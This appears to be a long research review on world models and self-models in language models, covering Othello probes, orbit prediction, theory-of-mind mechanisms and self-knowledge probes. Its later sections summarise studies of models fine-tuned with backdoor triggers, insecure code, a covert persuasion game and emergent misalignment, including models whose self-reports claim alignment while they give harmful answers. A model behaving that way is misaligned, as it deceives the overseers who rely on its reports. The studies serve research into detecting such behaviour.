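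Their main example was planetary motion. Kepler described the shape of planets' orbits, and Newton later explained the orbits by a force that depends on two bodies' masses and the distance between them, F = Gm₁m₂/r². The researchers trained a model with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fit its answers. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None resembled Newton's, and three contained no term for distance. When the researchers gave the true masses and positions to a comparison model, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

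Othello models also did badly. Vafa and colleagues gave each board position a random label, fine-tuned the models on a few labelled games, and checked whether different games that led to the same board received the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the standard design for language models) trained on Othello scored 0.70, and an untrained one scored 0.71. When they fine-tuned other networks to reconstruct the board, many of the reconstructions contained errors but still had exactly the same legal moves as the real board. They concluded that the networks often recover only enough of the board to work out which moves are legal.

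These findings conflict less with the earlier Othello results than they seem to. If a probe reads each square with 99.6% accuracy and its errors are independent, it will get all 64 squares right only about 77% of the time. Fine-tuning also tests what a network learns most easily, and the network may represent more than that. The fine-tuning results are still evidence against the idea that the network can use its board record for any task, since an explicit state can be useful for one task and help little with another.

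*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific explanation for the orbit result. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it started training with no information about which positions were close together. Even after training, a linear probe could recover only rough coordinates from the model, and a network without accurate distances cannot compute a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to make the predictions more stable.

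The new models learned different things depending on how many earlier positions they were given. When a model was given 100, a linear probe could recover the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but the force less well (about 0.9). When a model was given only two, a probe could recover the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. The models given more positions also made better predictions. An accurate predictor can therefore have an orderly model of its domain that differs from the one researchers were looking for.

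These probes do not establish that the network uses the force. Their result is not surprising, because a network given only two positions can hardly predict the next one without computing something close to the planet's acceleration. Liu and colleagues also note that the network does not produce Newton's equations. A readable force would be an explicit representation of the strength of the sun's current pull, while the law relating force to distance could remain implicit in the weights.

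Language models can also form representations during a single conversation, for instance when a prompt gives familiar words new meanings. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) describes cases in which a model forms these representations but does not use them. Frontier models that reason in writing sometimes use them, but imperfectly.

### What a capable agent's choices reveal

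Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that some kinds of competence are impossible without information about the domain. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability that each action, taken in each state, will lead to each possible next state. Othello-GPT's board record would not qualify, because it describes only the current state.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, in which every state is reachable from every other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent can see the current state, has at least two actions, and always acts the same way given the same history and goal. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n,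 the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ = 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 90% as often as an ideal agent.

In the proof, an outsider offers the agent bets. Suppose a lever opens a gate with a fixed probability p, which the outsider wants to find from the agent's choices. The outsider offers two goals for the next ten pulls: the gate opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. If p is 0.7, the chance of at most six openings is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%, so an ideal agent chooses "more than r" up to r = 6 and "at most r" from r = 7. Seeing the choice change at 7, the outsider can conclude, without anyone pulling the lever, that p lies between about 0.65 and 0.74.

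For an imperfect agent the switch is less exact, but the error in the estimate is never greater than

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 at a depth of 101 and 0.007 at a depth of 10,001. So even an agent that often fails must contain accurate information if it is competent at long enough goals. The formula gives no useful limit for goals with a single step. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is ideal only at achieving immediate outcomes, its choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities, because it has to know only which action is best, not how likely that action is to work.

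Real agents will rarely meet the assumption about every goal. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the researchers' agents failed some goals completely, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that agents see only in part. The result for random behaviour requires δ to be below one half.

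### Whether "recoverable" means "explicit"

The theorem does not show that the agent represents p explicitly. The outsider finds p by comparing the agent's choices across many goals, though the agent may only ever pursue one of them. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would pass the test, although no entry in it would stand for 0.7. In Kirsh's terms, the outsider has to do a lot of computing before the information becomes usable. Richens and colleagues say the theorem establishes that a world model is encoded in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan.

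They add that the model must be encoded in the agent's activations, because the activations determine what it does. This is true of the activations for all possible goals taken together. But while the agent pursues one goal, its activations need only determine the next action, and everything else may stay in the weights.

For practical reasons, a capable agent would arguably have something more explicit than a table. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so a complete table would soon be too large for any computer to store. A compact agent has to compute its choices, and the probabilities would be a convenient basis for doing so. But a large collection of local rules, like those in Othello-GPT, might also work. We could distinguish the two only by testing the agent's internal states.

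An older result shows more clearly the danger of reading too much into good performance. In 1970 Conant and Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that this "model" may be a policy that responds to every situation in the same way. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version: an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. They accept that these beliefs may be trivial and that the observer imposes them from outside. Richens and colleagues' theorem is more demanding because the outsider recovers the true probabilities, but in both cases someone outside the agent constructs the model.

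### Whether the theorem covers a model of oneself

The theorem recovers what will happen if the agent takes an action, but not which action the agent tends to take. A robot that pursued many goals involving its own battery would have to contain information about how fast the battery drains, because the battery would be part of its environment, but it would not need to mark the battery as its own. Virgo and colleagues similarly point out that when a regulator controls its own internal state, its model is still a model of its environment.

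Goals that require self-prediction would not easily close this gap. Suppose an agent has to announce whether it will accept a gamble and then act as announced. It can succeed by giving either answer and sticking to it, without knowing its usual attitude to risk. This resembles Gertler's case of finding out whether your toes are wiggling by wiggling them.

The theorem could apply if the agent had to deal with a separate copy of itself that it could not influence, because the copy's choices would then be facts about the environment with fixed probabilities. An agent that succeeded at enough different goals involving the copy would have to contain accurate information about the copy's tendencies, and so about its own. But the same reasoning would apply to a copy of any other model, so the agent might know what the copy does without connecting this to its own behavior. The information might also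 still be only implicit.

### From boards to selves

The Othello and street results suggest that variety in the training data matters, since random games and random walks led to more coherent models than expert games and shortest routes. The theorem likewise requires competence at many different goals. If self-knowledge works the same way, a stored sentence is enough for a model that only ever has to answer "Do you take risks?" A single state that serves many tasks would be more useful if the model must also predict its bets, adjust its advice about pensions and explain its past choices.

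Researchers can also adapt the tests to self-knowledge. If two copies of a model learn the same liking for risk from different training examples, they should describe themselves alike, just as two routes to the same intersection should allow the same next turns. Copies with different attitudes to risk should describe themselves differently. Unusual questions can serve as detours, since a memorised description may fail on them where a usable self-model would not. The Othello labels also suggest caution when a probe finds nothing. A probe that tries to distinguish "the assistant" from "the user" might fail because the network instead distinguishes the current speaker from the other one.

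The comparison does not extend to why a network would form the representation. Othello-GPT has to reconstruct the board because the board affects which moves are legal and the input does not show it. A model's preference for risk is in its weights and affects its choices whether or not any internal state represents it, so the model does not need to represent that preference to choose bets. It would need to do so for tasks in which the right answer depends on what it would do elsewhere. Such tasks are rare in text written by people, but developers can add them to a model's training.

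## Representations of oneself and of others found inside models

Representing other minds helps a language model predict text written by people, while representing its own tendencies helps little. To continue a story, for example, a model often has to keep track of a character's false belief, which the text may never state. If a model knows itself the same way it knows others, it might also use these representations for self-knowledge. Psychologists who study children have long asked whether someone can track a belief without representing it.

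### What children know about other minds

Theory of mind is the ability to ascribe beliefs, desires and other mental states to oneself and others. Psychologists usually test it with the false-belief task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. An experimenter asks a child where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, so a child who considers only the marble's actual location will answer wrongly. According to *Why can some implicit Theory of Mind tasks be replicated*, researchers traditionally held that this ability develops between the ages of three and five.

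Much younger children seemed to pass tests that didn't require them to answer questions. In anticipatory-looking tasks, researchers record where a child looks when the character comes back. In 2007 Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported that 25-month-olds looked in advance to where a character with a false belief would search.

Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed in 2009 that people track beliefs with two systems. One is slow and flexible, and represents beliefs as beliefs. The other is fast and records only where a person last encountered an object. A record that links Sally, the marble and the basket is enough to predict where Sally will search, though it doesn't represent her as taking anything to be true. The fast system should fail when a belief depends on how someone thinks of a thing, as when Sally doesn't realise the masked man in the street is her neighbour. On this proposal,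 a toddler tracks Sally's belief by representing something simpler that usually goes with it.

Infants may not tie the beliefs they represent to a particular person. Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020), in *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, showed 16-month-olds a scene in which a character held a true or false belief, then replaced the character with a newcomer who knew nothing about the scene. In both cases, the infants attributed the first character's belief to the newcomer.

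The looking results are now in doubt. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to reproduce the 2007 finding in 48 two- and three-year-olds, and again in a preregistered study of 78 children aged 25 months. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, then reported a larger attempt that used the original materials and involved two of the original researchers. They tested 160 toddlers and found no evidence that the children anticipated the character's action. Unless toddlers anticipate the action, the method can't reveal what they think the character believes. *Implicit Theory of Mind under realistic social circumstances measured with mobile eye-tracking* lists failed replications of other methods, including ones that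 measure how long infants look at a surprising event.

Researchers also disagree about what success in a false-belief task would mean. Barone, Wenzel and colleagues (2022), in *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?*, point out that a child might track only what the character could see. The effect that Apperly and Butterfill explain with two systems may therefore be weaker than people thought, or absent. Their distinction still applies to language models, which answer many false-belief tasks correctly and whose internal states researchers can examine directly.

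### A story character and an observing "self"

An early study, *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024), looked for two points of view inside a small model, Mistral-7B. The study gave the model short stories, each followed by a statement. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The statement might be "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". Each statement had two true-or-false labels, one according to Noor and one according to an "oracle", a spectator who knows everything in the story.

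Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes on the model's attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. The probes could predict the oracle's view from many heads. For the character's view, they did no better than chance on most heads, but reached over 80% accuracy on a group in the middle layers. The researchers then steered the most informative heads while the model answered questions about what characters believed. The table gives the share of stories the model got right. The "joint direction" points towards statements that the character accepts and the oracle rejects.

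| Model and steering | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral, away from the oracle's view | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Mistral, joint direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek, none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, joint direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Steering made Mistral much better at telling the two versions of each story apart. In DeepSeek, another small model, it mostly replaced one kind of error with another, and the share of stories for which the model got both versions right hardly changed. The joint direction that Zhu and colleagues found using questions about beliefs also raised Mistral's accuracy at predicting what characters with false beliefs would do, from 30% to 40%. The direction therefore affects more than one kind of answer, but it doesn't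 make the model fully able to reason about beliefs.

The study's title calls the oracle's view the model's "self", but the label records only whether a statement is true in the story. Any attentive reader or other model would agree with it. *Agentic Large Language Models* interprets the result as a distinction between self and other, with the model as the all-knowing reader. This interpretation assumes the model believes whatever is true in the story, but a model can follow a novel in which Lyon is the capital of France and still answer "Paris" when asked about the real country.

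A story that misleads its reader would be a better test. If the narrator mentions the swap only in the last line, a model that has read up to that line should share Noor's false belief. A probe for the model's own view and a probe for what is true in the story would then give different answers. Until someone runs such a test, the simplest reading is that the character probe detects a character's point of view and the "self" probe detects a fact about the milk. Zhu and colleagues warn against taking their study as evidence of self-awareness.

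According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Bortoletto and colleagues found that models' representations of an all-knowing observer's view were fairly robust, but their representations of other people's beliefs changed with prompt variations that should not have mattered.

### How a model keeps track of a belief

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how Llama-3-70B gets from a story to an answer about what a character believes. For example, they gave it a story in which Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and asked what Carla believes the cup contains. They then ran the model on a second story, in which the right answer, "tea", came first, and copied activations from the end of that question to the end of the original one.

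When Prakash and colleagues copied activations from after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as if it had already looked up the drink. When they copied from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", which was wrong for both questions. Activations in those layers evidently carried something like "the drink mentioned first", which picked out the beer in the original story. In this process, which they call a lookback, the model marks characters, objects and drinks by their order of appearance and uses the marks to find the right drink when a question requires it. If, in the story, one character can watch the other, the model also marks that relation and uses it to update its representation of what the watcher knows.

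The marks help the model locate information but don't show whether it is a fact or a belief. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tested for this distinction with prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In three families of models, they found a small set of directions that carried the colour. Copying the activations along these directions from a prompt about another colour changed the model's answer to that colour. But a set trained to control answers about beliefs had 89% to 95% as much effect on answers about reality, so it carried the colour without labelling it as believed.

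A separate set of directions, active at the end of the question, determined which colour the model reported. Copying these from one prompt to another could switch the answer from what Anna thinks to what is true, without also copying the first prompt's colour. The model therefore represents "blue" in one state and uses another to select Anna's point of view. By Dienes and Perner's standard, these two states do not form a single representation of "Anna believes the cup is blue", but the model may not need one to answer correctly.

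A model may not even need a state specific to beliefs to track a false belief. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compared false beliefs with two kinds of outdated record that involve no mind. One was a photograph of a food truck that its owner later moved to another street. The other was a line of Python code. If a is a list, "b = a.copy()" makes a separate copy that keeps its old values when a changes, while "b = a" makes b change along with a.

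In Qwen2.5-14B, mostly the same middle-layer attention heads registered when the belief, the photograph or the copy no longer matched the current situation. Different heads in later layers then retrieved the answer. The researchers measured how much each head influenced the model's answers in each task. The pattern for false beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and at 0.90 with the pattern for code. They also steered the heads in the belief task with directions taken from each kind of prompt. Directions from photographs moved answers about beliefs 111% as much as directions from belief stories did, and directions from code moved them 75% as much. Transfer to the other tasks was weaker. In the code task, directions from beliefs and photographs had less than 40% of the effect of the code's own direction.

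Neuroscientists have found a region of the human brain that responds more strongly to false beliefs than to false photographs. Sahin and colleagues found no comparable specialisation, though they note that some may exist elsewhere in the model and that their stories had a simple, regular structure. On this evidence, the state represents that a record is out of date, whether the record is a person's belief or a photograph. That resembles Apperly and Butterfill's fast system, which predicts what people will do from something simpler than a belief. The model explicitly represents the content and the mismatch, but these experiments don't show that it also represents Sally's state of mind as a belief.

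In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) designed tasks in which a model has to act on what it or someone else knows, rather than just describe it. Models released before mid-2025 failed all the tasks. More recent ones matched people at modelling what others know, but even the best failed the task about themselves unless they could reason in writing first. Any self-model that helped them may therefore have formed only as they wrote. The result also counts against the idea that a model automatically gains an internal self-model once it can track other people's knowledge, as would be expected if models understood themselves simply by applying the methods they use for others.

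### Whether the model knows the answer

A model's knowledge of what it knows is the most promising place to look for a state about the model itself. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025) describes two earlier results. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues found that language models could usually judge whether answers they had given were correct. In 2024 Ferrando and colleagues found directions that separated names a model knew something about from names it did not. Chat models reused these directions to decline questions about unknown people and things.

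A model may judge its own finished answer without using any information about itself, since it can check that answer as it would check anyone else's. The known-name directions are closer to self-knowledge, because a name's familiarity depends on the model's own training and because the directions affect what the model does. But they may indicate only that a name is well known. Familiarity with a name is also a poor guide to whether the model knows a particular fact. Gemma 2 2B, a small model, recalled some facts and missed others for 1,865 of the 3,669 names that Tamoyan and colleagues used.

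They therefore looked for a signal about each fact separately. They gave models unfinished statements about football players, films, cities and songs. They counted a fact as "known" if most tokens of the right answer were among the model's 500 most probable continuations, and as "forgotten" if most were in the least probable 30% of its vocabulary. A linear probe at the end of the statement, before the model answered, distinguished known from forgotten facts with 82% accuracy in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 51% for a random baseline. In Pythia 12B, a much larger model, the probe reached 79%, compared with 67% for the baseline, and in the smallest model it did no better than the baseline.

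The definition of "known" is generous, since it can include a fact even when the model ranks the right answer 400th and so gives a different one. The probe also only had to separate the clearest cases. More importantly, these results don't show whether the signal reflects what this model has memorized or just how obscure the fact is.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, from a model's activations at the end of a question, whether it would answer correctly. They then trained other probes to make the same predictions from the activations of a different model that had read the same question. The second model's activations should work just as well if the probes detect something about the question, but less well if they detect something about the first model's own memory.

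On complete test sets, with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, a model's own activations did not reliably predict its success better than another model's activations did. Gemma's activations had a small advantage in predicting its own success on factual questions, but they were also usually the best at predicting the other models' success, so they may have contained a better estimate of how hard each question was.

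But this comparison could have hidden a real advantage. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so one model's results alone could predict the other's about four times out of five. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, probes on a model's own activations did better than probes on the other model's in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets. The advantage was close to zero in early layers and grew with depth, which fits the idea that it comes from the model's attempt to retrieve the fact.

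In mathematics, a model's own activations were no better than other models' at predicting whether it would answer correctly, even on questions where the models disagreed. On one set of school-level problems, other models' activations were better predictors at most layers. Whether a model can solve such a problem seems to depend mainly on the problem, so another capable model can predict it equally well.

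The factual advantage is real but small. In a version that added a larger model as a possible outsider, a probe on Gemma's own activations scored about 0.53 on disputed trivia questions, averaged over layers, going by the published differences. The best outsider scored about 0.50, no better than chance. The test also puts the outsider at a disadvantage, because one model succeeds on these questions exactly where the other fails, so any sign of the outsider's own success in its activations makes the prediction worse. The gap is good evidence that activations carry something specific to each model, but it probably exaggerates what an outsider would miss in ordinary use, since the full test sets showed almost no difference.

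This is still the clearest case so far of a state that is about the model and not just a topic. It probably indicates something like "a memory is coming up". It may not indicate whether the memory is right, because Chi and colleagues, as cited by Ashuach and colleagues, found that activations look the same when a model recalls a false association as when it recalls a true one. The study also does not show that the model uses the signal or connects it with itself. In Dienes and Perner's analysis, a state can be about one's own recall while the "I" in "I know this" remains implicit.

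### Directions tied to self-description

In *From Imitation to Introspection*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for self-representation by training probes for ten concepts that they associate with self-consciousness, including belief, intention, self-reflection, harm and awareness of one's situation. The probes were usually most accurate in the middle layers. But they learned to separate correct from incorrect answers in existing sets of test questions. The intention questions came from a test of why shoppers buy things, the belief and self-reflection questions from a test about characters in conversation, and the harm questions from a test of dangerous knowledge.

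A probe can pass such a test by detecting that an answer about a shopper is right, so most of the ten results are about topics or characters. The questions on situational awareness are about the model itself, but a probe for correct answers still need not find a state that represents the model, because the right answer may be a memorised fact about AI systems. Chen and colleagues also steered along the directions they had found, but this rarely improved performance on the four concepts they tried, and performance often collapsed at higher strengths. Fine-tuning on the questions worked better than steering.

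In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared models' states with the models' own reports of them. They studied wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. To make a probe for wellbeing, they instructed a model to answer neutral questions happily or sadly and took the difference between the average activations for the two instructions. Across 100 ten-turn conversations, they repeatedly asked the model to rate, for example, how happy it was from 0 to 9, and removed each question and answer before the conversation continued.

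The ratings were only weakly related to the model's state before the question. Over the ten turns, the probe readings for wellbeing, interest and focus fell on average, while the model's ratings of them rose. Even where a rating and its probe clearly moved together, the probe's reading before the question explained only 2% of the variation in ratings, compared with about 14% for a reading taken just as the model began its answer. Asking for a rating moved the probe's reading by about three standard deviations, and so did asking about the length of the last reply. A user who asks "How happy are you?" may therefore get a report on the state that the question produced.

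Steering the models by adding or subtracting the directions changed the ratings as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, which shows that the directions affect the ratings. But a rating was most closely associated with the probe for the same state in only 9 of the 32. The models' ratings of themselves also resembled their ratings of how the user seemed. Larger models distinguished themselves from the user somewhat better, but their ratings did not match the particular state any more closely.

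Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the probes may measure the emotion a text expresses. That would fit how they built the probes, from answers in a happy or sad style, and they cite other work in which emotion probes responded to the feelings of any character in a text. These directions most likely represent a manner of speaking, which the model uses when it has to choose a number. The later reading could also partly reflect the number itself, since the model was about to write it. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and reasoning might have helped them draw on the earlier conversation.

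The format of a conversation can change how a model talks about itself. A chat model normally receives text in a chat template, a set of markers that show where each turn begins and who is speaking. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) asked eight small chat models questions such as "What does it feel like to be you?" with and without the template. With the template, 53% of answers contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI", and 1% claimed feelings or experiences. Without it, disclaimers fell to 36% and claims of feelings or experiences rose to 15%, although the models' weights were the same.

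In the three models that Maczan examined, the directions for the two voices, one denying experience and the other asserting it, had cosine similarities between 0.17 and 0.44 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated). If the voices were opposite ends of a single scale, the values would be near −1. Steering away from disclaimers also left claims of experience mostly unchanged, so a model can apparently stop saying "I'm just an AI" without starting to say "I feel".

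Adding the disclaimer direction to a model without the template brought disclaimers back to at least their usual level. In Gemma 2 9B, for instance, they rose from 52% to 75%, the same rate as with the template. The control was less clear in Qwen, where a random direction of the same size lowered disclaimers by 25 percentage points. Maczan could steer claims of experience in only two of the three models.

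These directions, too, are best understood as ways of speaking, because nothing in the experiment connects either of them with a fact about the model that could make its words true or false. Like the bread direction, the disclaimer direction may only make certain words more likely. To show that it represents the model as an AI, researchers would have to find that changing it also changed the model's answers to other questions about itself, such as whether it has a body or can remember yesterday's conversation, but not its answers about other AI systems.

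## Whether reports of trained behaviour depend on that behaviour

Researchers who search a finished model for a state about itself have to guess what that state would look like. They can avoid some of the guesswork by training a new behaviour into the model and then asking it to describe itself. If the description changes with the behaviour, the model is not just repeating text about AI assistants from its earlier training data. Showing that the change in behaviour caused the change in the description is harder.

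### Training on choices, asking about character

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, fine-tuned models on examples that showed a behaviour without describing it. In one set, each example offered a risky option and a safe one, such as a 50% chance of a large reward or a smaller, certain one. The training answer was always the risky option, but nothing labelled it as risky. Afterwards, the models described themselves as risk-seeking in conversations that contained none of those choices. Models trained to pick the safe option described themselves as cautious.

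The method also worked for behaviours unrelated to gambling. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a model that learned to write code with security flaws and could then state "The code I write is insecure". Other models learned a game called Make Me Say, in which the player has to get someone to say a target word, such as "ring", without using the word or revealing the aim. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated these experiments on open models and included some indirect questions, such as asking a model to define the word it was trying to make the user say, or to name a film with that word in the title. A model that answers correctly can use the target word in tasks other than playing the game.

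This design rules out two ways a model could describe itself correctly without representing itself. The model cannot infer its tendencies from past choices, because the conversation contains none, and relying on an old description of AI assistants would give the wrong answer. It could still imagine a gamble and report what it would choose, or draw on a description that the training has changed. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Self-Interpretability* that either the models have some access to their new tendencies, or the training that taught them to take risks also taught them to say that they take risks.

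### One direction for choosing and describing

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on risky or safe choices, using LoRA adapters, to examine what the training changes inside the model. With an adapter on only one layer, around layer 22, the model described its attitude to risk as accurately as it did with adapters on every layer.

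An adapter can add a different vector to the activations for each input. To see whether this one did, Wang and colleagues recorded the vectors it added at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the pairwise cosine similarities between these 40 vectors were close to 1 or −1, so the vectors lay along almost the same line and the adapter was doing roughly what a steering vector does. Wang and colleagues then trained a steering vector on the choices directly, and it worked at least as well as the adapter.

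Wang and colleagues also checked which tokens the direction would favour if it fed straight into the model's output. For a model trained to play safe, the top ten included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and words for reduction in several other languages, as well as "clarinet". They suggest that the model already had a representation of risk or caution that it used for many purposes. On this account, training on the choices only had to add that direction, which then also affected what the model wrote about itself.

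An invented example shows how training on choices could also change a model's self-descriptions. Let s be the amount of "risk" in the activations. Suppose the model's score for taking a gamble is −1 + s, its score for calling itself risky is −2 + 1.5s, and both scores are turned into probabilities with the formula used for a probe's score. When s is 0, the model has a 27% chance of taking the gamble and a 12% chance of answering "risky". If training on choices raises s to 2, both chances rise to 73%, even though the training examples contained no self-descriptions.

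It is still a hypothesis that training finds an existing concept. In the other tasks Wang and colleagues studied, such as working out an unnamed function from its inputs and outputs, the top tokens made no obvious sense. For those functions, training runs with different random starting points also produced vectors with little in common. A direction that works may not be the one the model normally uses for the concept.

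In one of their experiments, they trained the model to take risks only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt, an arrangement known as a backdoor. The model behaved almost perfectly, but it was worse than the original model at reporting whether it had a backdoor. Betley and colleagues had got better results. Surprisingly, a steering vector that was always present could produce this conditional behaviour, perhaps by changing which earlier tokens the model attended to. The model could therefore follow the rule "take risks when the trigger appears" without a state that represented the rule, much as Cummins's chess program executes an instruction about its queen.

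### How little training it takes

Bozoukov and colleagues reduced the adapter to the smallest possible size, rank 1 on one layer, and chose the best layer for each behaviour. They compared it with rank-32 adapters on every layer and with a trained steering vector. The table gives the share of answers that they classified as "self-aware" because they correctly described the trained behaviour.

| Trained behaviour | Rank 1, one layer | Rank 32, all layers | Steering vector |
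|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Make Me Say, "ring" | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Make Me Say, "spring" | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The perfect score for risk is less impressive than it looks. One question was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", and the model had to reply with a single word, so anything that made "risk" more likely would produce the right answer. The questions about Make Me Say required more, and the scores were lower.

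Bozoukov and colleagues also tested whether the model had acquired a general ability to describe its new behaviour. They trained copies of Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B on risky choices and on insecure code, and derived three vectors for each behaviour. The nine cosine similarities between the two sets ranged from −0.27 to 0.19, so the two sets were almost unrelated. When they removed the insecure-code components from the risk vectors, at least 92% of the answers about risk were still correct. Using the risk vectors on questions about code gave scores of only 0.18 to 0.22, and using the insecure-code vectors on questions about risk gave 0.10 or 0.11.

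These results make it unlikely that each round of training built the same new self-model. They don't rule out a self-model that existed before training, because the directions reflect only what the training changed. If the model already had some way of reporting its traits, both adapters could use it without altering it.

### A trait that belongs to nobody in particular

If Wang and colleagues are right, the fine-tuned model explicitly represents risk, since both its choices and its descriptions of its behaviour depend on the direction. But the direction stands only for "risk", not for the fuller claim "I take risks". In Dienes and Perner's terms, the self may remain implicit even though the content is explicit.

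Researchers could help show whether the model represents the trait as belonging to anyone in particular by asking the same model whether a careful accountant, the user or another company's AI system prefers risk or safety. The example questions that Bozoukov and colleagues list for risk and code are all about the model itself, so the answers cannot settle this.

Related experiments suggest that judgements about others might well shift. In concept injection, researchers add a concept's vector to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes a version in which the steered models were asked about a fictional model instead. They often reported an injection in the fictional model at about the same rate as in themselves, although they had no evidence about it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*,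 found that a model's answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its behaviour as well as its answers about itself did.

A shift in both kinds of answer would not prove that the model lacked self-knowledge. People who enjoy risk may also overestimate how much others enjoy it, and a model that understands others by simulating them would probably make the same mistake. It is useful to compare the sizes of the shifts, because a self-model would let the model report that it takes risks and that the accountant does not.

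### Two paths from training to report

Even an answer that applies only to the model might not depend on the behaviour it describes. In a grounded report, training produces a liking for risk, which then produces the statement "I take risks". But training might instead produce the liking and the statement separately, without either causing the other. The statement would still be true, and it would still change when researchers changed the training. In 2025 Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett named this problem causal bypassing. Betley and colleagues had already acknowledged that their results might come from a common cause.

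Training could have this second effect by changing the character that the model writes, even though the statement appears in none of the examples. A bold character would both take the bet and call themselves bold, so the model would not have to use one answer to produce the other.

Whether the mechanism in the invented example involves bypassing depends on what the report describes. If "I take risks" describes the amount of risk in the activations, the report is grounded, because it depends on that amount. If it describes how often the model gambles, the report bypasses that behaviour, because the choice and the report are two effects of one cause. If an engineer changed the choice score from −1 + s to −5 + s and left s at 2, the model would gamble only 5% of the time but still call itself risky 73% of the time.

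One way to look for such a gap is to reverse the training. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff did this for emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly in general, in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026). They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, and then on correct answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, average harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71 after the first training and fell to 0.43 after the second. The models' ratings of their own harmfulness rose from 0.04 to 0.62 and then fell to 0.14. Across these and similar models trained on code, the correlation between harmfulness and self-rating was 0.79.

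This correlation helps anyone who wants to use self-ratings as a warning, but it doesn't rule out bypassing, since the second round of training could also have changed the behaviour and the report separately. After retraining, the largest model became nearly harmless again, with a score of 0.18, while the smaller ones remained more harmful than their self-ratings suggested. That gap fits the bypassing explanation, though part of it may come from the scoring, because Vaugrante and colleagues counted only the most harmful of ten answers to each question.

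Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a much clearer separation between self-reports and behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad example, then asked each model whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI system or one of a misaligned system. Models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time, yet in ten attempts at each test question, they gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions respectively.

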